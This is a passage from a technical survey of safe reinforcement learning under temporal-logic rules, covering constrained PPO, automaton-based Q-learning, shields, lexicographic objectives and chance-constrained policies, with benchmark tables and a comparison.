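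On the slippery grid, even the best trip to C enters A with probability 0.488. If the probability of entering A is limited to 0.1, the agent can set out for C in only about one episode in five.

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses such monitors for several rules at once. Each rule has its own weight, so a collision can count for more than drifting out of a lane. A goal keeps generating costs until the agent reaches it. The paper's program, PPO-LTL, adds up the costs and adjusts the multipliers after each PPO update. This lengthened training by only 1% to 4%.

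They tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, with three training runs per method:

| Method | Collision rate | Average number of collisions | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.262 | 8 | 1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.233 | 103 | 8% |
| PPO-LTL, strict limit | 0.143 | 154 | 8% |
| PPO-LTL, looser limit | 0.170 | 10 | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize the 45% drop in the collision rate from plain PPO to the strict version. But the standard deviation was about 0.11 for both, and the strict version had far more collisions by the other measure, in much shorter episodes. Its average cost was 0.25, above its limit of 0.02. There is a better case that the looser version succeeded, since it completed more of the route with few collisions. In ZonesEnv, plain PPO hit walls in 3.7% of cases and the two versions of PPO-LTL in 4.3% and 4.7%, so the constraints brought no visible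 improvement.

The convergence theorem shows only that the updates approach the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where small changes to the policy or the multiplier no longer help much. The policy at such a point can be far from the best one.

### Satisfying the formula first

A designer may not know what probability of success to require. In *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) require the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula. Among the policies that achieve it, the agent should choose the one with the highest ordinary reward.

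Since nobody can compute these probabilities from finite episodes, they use a substitute V, which rewards visits to accepting states and discounts only at those visits. The agent then maximizes R + λV, where R is the expected ordinary reward. Here a fixed multiplier can be enough. Suppose that every policy outside the best group falls short of the highest V by more than ε. Ordinary rewards between R_min and R_max can differ by at most (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ) in total, so the formula always takes precedence if

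λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε · (1 − γ)).

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, λ must be above 10,000. The same reasoning applies to the penalty multiplier C_p, which must outweigh the longest detour.

The gap ε exists if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. It usually disappears if the agent can randomize its actions, because a policy that takes a wrong turn with a tiny probability is only slightly worse than the best one. Shah and colleagues use stochastic policies in their experiments and treat λ as a hyperparameter.

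They also make the reward less sparse with CyclER (cycle experience replay). Before training, a program lists the routes through the automaton that lead to an accepting state, and the cycles that return to one. After each episode, it checks how far the agent got along each of them, and rewards the agent according to the one with the most progress. Suppose the task is to keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region while avoiding a blue one, and the agent has visited red and then green. The agent would get two thirds of the full reward for the route "red, then green, then yellow", but only half for "red, then green and yellow at once", so the program uses the first.

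In three simulated environments, agents trained with CyclER reached an accepting state 1.8 to 2.6 times per run on average. The same objective without CyclER led to no visits at all, because the agents pursued the ordinary reward and ignored the formula. The multiplier had a sharp effect in one of the environments:

| λ | Visits to an accepting state | Ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
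| 200 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

When no policy can satisfy the formula, every policy has probability 0 of doing so, and the constraint excludes none of them. On the ten-cell grid with both A and B forbidden, V is 0 for every policy, so the agent maximizes its ordinary reward regardless of which forbidden cells it crosses. For endless tasks that are bound to fail eventually, V still rewards the visits the agent makes before the failure.

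### Learning which actions are safe

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) argue in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* that, for a hard rule, the agent only needs to know whether it will ever break the rule, and that this is easier to learn than a long sum of future costs. Their method therefore doesn't add costs up.

The ACQL algorithm takes its safety conditions and goals from the automaton. In the automaton for F C ∧ G ¬A, the transition from q₀ to the trap occurs when A is true, so "not A" is the safety condition in q₀, and C is the next goal. The agent learns one function that estimates the reward of an action and another that estimates its safety, which is the smallest margin by which the agent will meet the safety condition from then on. A negative margin means a violation. The agent takes the action with the highest reward among those with a positive safety value. It also learns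 from failed attempts through hindsight experience replay, which treats a place the agent reached by accident as if it had been the goal.

The ACQL experiments used a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot, with five training runs for each task. When the robot had to reach a goal and keep out of one region, ACQL succeeded in 85% to 100% of episodes. A reward-machine agent succeeded in at most 4%, but it also failed most tasks without an unsafe region. The third method trains a separate policy for each goal and subtracts 1,000 for every unsafe step. It completed two goals in sequence in 91% to 99% of episodes, but with an unsafe region its success rate fell to between 0% and 15%. A large penalty therefore does not guarantee that an agent learns to avoid a region and still reach its goal.

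When Manganaris and colleagues replaced the smallest margin with the usual sum of costs, success on the safety tasks fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. They also took a policy trained in simulation and ran it on a real robot arm inside a storage cabinet.

The convergence result guarantees that the final policy will never break the rule, "if possible". If no action has a positive safety value, the selection rule leaves the agent no action to choose. The safety value is also an average, so when actions can fail, an action that sometimes breaks the rule can still pass the test. For example, an action that leaves a margin of 0.5 four times in five and −0.5 otherwise averages 0.3, so it passes despite breaking the rule one time in five. The agent has no protection during training, since it learns which actions are unsafe by trying them.

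### Shields

A shield protects the agent from its first step. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, which appeared at a conference in 2018, adapted the idea from earlier work on correcting the output of unreliable systems. A program builds the shield before training begins:

1. It translates the safety formula into an automaton. The designer supplies a second automaton, a rough model of the environment that must include everything the environment could do.
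2. It combines the two into a game. In each round the environment chooses the next observation and the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if it ever breaks the rule.
3. It removes every state in which the environment can leave the agent without a safe reply, and repeats this until nothing changes. From the states that remain, the agent can always avoid losing.
4. In each remaining state, the shield permits exactly those actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.

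In one example of shielding, a 100-litre water tank must never overflow or run dry. The valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres.

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works with an agent that has finished learning, but it must stay in place because the agent may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield replaces.

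By construction, an agent in one of the remaining states always has at least one safe action. This guarantee can fail in two ways. If the starting state is not one of these, no policy can guarantee safety, and the shield does not identify the least bad option. If the environment does something that the model excludes, the game counts as won, so the shield permits every action from then on.

On the ordinary ten-cell grid, a shield for G ¬A blocks the moves into A, and the agent can learn to take the high road. On the slippery grid, any action in t2, t3 or t4 might end in A, so the shield rules out those cells and blocks the move from t1 to t2. An agent at the start can then move between b1 and t1 but never reach C, even though the high road would have succeeded with probability 0.512. This kind of shield ignores probabilities, so it blocks any action that risks a violation, however unlikely,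 even when that makes the goal unreachable. It also can't make the agent reach the goal. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that shields usually need a model and cover only safety formulas. For learning from recorded data, they instead add a term for the whole formula to the training loss. The term has a fixed weight, so it works like a penalty.

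### Shields for changing rules

A new rule normally requires a new shield. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) reduce the delay this causes for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. The designer lists the areas that might turn out to be unsafe, and the program computes a shield for each in advance. At run time, the program keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields permit.

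Combining shields can leave a state with no permitted action. For example, suppose the agent can leave a cell only through A or through B. If the shield for A permits one exit and the shield for B permits the other, neither exit is permitted by both. The program then removes the cell, blocks the moves that could lead into it, and repeats the check. Two negated tasks under prioritized safety cause a similar conflict, and there the agent may chatter. Shields combine more reliably than value functions because each shield stores every safe action, while a value function mainly reflects a single best path. A shielded agent may still fail to make progress.

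Preparing the shields took a few minutes, and adapting them took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step. Computing a new shield each time was up to five times slower. A new rule can also be dangerous if it takes effect when the robot is somewhere the new shield doesn't cover. To prevent this, Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond the robot's sensors as unsafe, and keep the old shield until the new one covers the robot's position. The robot had no collisions in the tests.

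*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) goes beyond pure safety rules by using deadlines. A deadline, such as "visit the charger within 90 steps", turns a liveness property into a rule that a finite path can break. In this method, the formula stays the same but the targets move unpredictably.

At each step, the program calculates how much time the agent has to spare in the worst case. Suppose the deadline is 30 steps away and the charger is 12 metres away. The charger can move 0.2 metres per step, so the agent may have to cover 12 + 0.2 · 30 = 18 metres. If the agent moves 1 metre per step and a disturbance can slow it by 0.1, it needs 20 steps and has 10 to spare. While there is enough time, the agent follows its learned policy. As the margin shrinks, the program adds the smallest correction that will still get the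 agent to the charger on time.

If full speed isn't enough, the program relaxes the deadline by as little as it can. A theorem bounds the delay, but the bound depends on how much the program had to relax its condition, so it isn't known in advance. During training, agents met the 90-step recharging rule in 99.56% of episodes. With two randomly moving targets and a charger to visit, the figure was 95.2%, and most failures were late arrivals. The method assumes that the agent can move in any direction at once and that the speed limits are known. Of the shields described here, this one comes closest to minimum violation, because it can break its own rule slightly.

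### Objectives in order

Lexicographic reinforcement learning applies the idea behind ranked rules in planning to an agent that has no model. The definition in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) narrows the set of all policies one objective at a time. It first keeps the policies that come within a tolerance ε₁ of the best result on the first objective. From these, it keeps those within ε₂ of the best remaining result on the second, and so on.

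A lexicographic agent whose first objective is to stay out of A, with a tolerance of 0, will take a detour of any length to avoid a 1% risk of entering it. Under the penalties of Leahy and colleagues, an agent accepts that risk to save ten steps. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the lexicographic agent also takes the shortcut, but in this case the designer has chosen the acceptable risk directly.

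Tolerances make learning harder. Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state using the values of the next states. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this equation doesn't apply to such tasks. They also note that earlier algorithms were heuristics without guarantees, and that some could fail to reach the goal. For example, suppose a route has two shortcuts, each with a 2% risk. An agent that applies a 2% tolerance in each state separately accepts both, for a total risk of almost 4%. Whether the second shortcut is acceptable depends on whether the agent took the first. Tercan and Prabhu propose a method that optimizes the policy directly.

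In 2021, Ernst Moritz Hahn and colleagues extended the approach to ordered lists of omega-regular tasks. The agent first maximizes the probability of satisfying the first formula, then that of the second among the policies that do so, and so on. In the same year, Alper Kamil Bozkurt and colleagues used a fixed order, with safety first, then an LTL task, then ordinary reward.

On the slippery grid, the agent's behavior depends on the order of the two formulas. If F C comes first and G ¬A second, the agent is certain to reach C, since it can continue after slipping into A. It takes the high road because that route gives it the best chance, 0.512, of avoiding A on the way. If G ¬A comes first, the agent never goes beyond t1, just as it would with a shield. Like the first of the 2013 planners, this approach gives the agent no reason to limit the damage after it breaks a rule, unless the designer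 adds an objective that measures the damage.

### Policies that give up on purpose

Schmid and colleagues study a related problem in which a robot must reach a target safely with at least a given probability, a requirement called a joint chance constraint, at the lowest expected cost. If the robot has to succeed only 60% of the time, the standard solution may keep it near the start in the other 40% of runs, since a robot that doesn't move uses hardly any energy. In one test, the failed runs had an average cost of 0.68 and the successful ones 16.23. The constrained agent on the ten-cell grid behaved the same way, staying at home in half of its episodes.

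The remedy is to count only the cost of successful runs, because a drone's remaining battery doesn't matter once it has crashed. Taken literally, this would create a new incentive to crash whenever a run's cost gets high. The program is therefore allowed to leave any run out of the calculation, but a run it leaves out doesn't count towards the required 60%. The resulting robot always tries to reach the target, so its failures are now accidental. In the same test, it used a narrow gap between obstacles, and the average cost of its successful runs was 14.31.

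When the map is known, the program can compute this policy exactly by adding the cost so far to the state. For an agent that has to learn, they use what they call a lexicographic framework:

1. The agent trains from random starting points with a large multiplier λ, so that it learns to reach the target safely from anywhere.
2. It continues from the real starting point, still with a large λ.
3. The program then lowers λ until the success rate is close to the required one.

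Here, "lexicographic" describes the order of training. The final policy trades safety for lower cost until the success rate falls to about 60%, so it doesn't put safety strictly first.

In three of four environments, successful runs had higher costs under the learned policies than under the computed ones. In the environment with the gap, for example, the cost was 16.30 against 14.31, and the learned policy never used the gap. Schmid and colleagues suspect that an agent trained to be as safe as possible finds it hard to discover riskier routes later. The problem has no solution if the required probability cannot be achieved, such as 0.6 for a clean trip to C on the slippery grid.

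### How the approaches compare

Leahy and colleagues describe minimum violation as the weaker of their two notions of safety. Both are weaker than a shield because the agent must enter the unwanted regions during training to learn about the penalties. But the agent can take on new tasks immediately, and under minimum violation it still reaches its goal when every path there crosses an unwanted region. Most of the other methods handle a single task, and several of them abandon that task when a conflict arises.

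| Method | Knowledge needed | Safety during training | When the goal and the rule conflict | New rules without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum violation, Leahy and colleagues | labels and a bound on detours | none | reaches the goal through as few regions as possible | yes, any Boolean formula over the learned regions |
| Prioritized safety, Leahy and colleagues | the same, plus the regions a user might forbid | none | crosses a forbidden region or stops, depending on the penalties | yes, for bans trained in advance |
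| Constrained MDP with a multiplier | a cost and a limit | usually none | gives up the goal often enough to meet the limit | no |
| Shah and colleagues | the formula's automaton | none | puts the formula first, but ignores it if no policy can make any progress on it | no |
| Manganaris and colleagues | the automaton and numerical safety margins | none | rejects actions it expects to be unsafe, with no rule for when all are | no |
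| Shield, Alshiekh and colleagues | a model that covers all possible behaviour | guaranteed if the model is right | gives up the goal | only with a newly computed shield |
| Shield, Corsi and colleagues | a model and a list of possible rules | guaranteed if the model is right | gives up the goal | yes, for rules on the list |
| Shield, Yüksel and colleagues | speed limits of the agent and targets | 95.2% to 99.56% of episodes in tests | arrives late, by as little as possible | targets can move, but the formula is fixed |
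| Lexicographic learning | an order and tolerances | none | sacrifices whichever comes later in the order | no |
| Learner of Schmid and colleagues | a required probability of success | none | accepts failures up to the permitted share | no |
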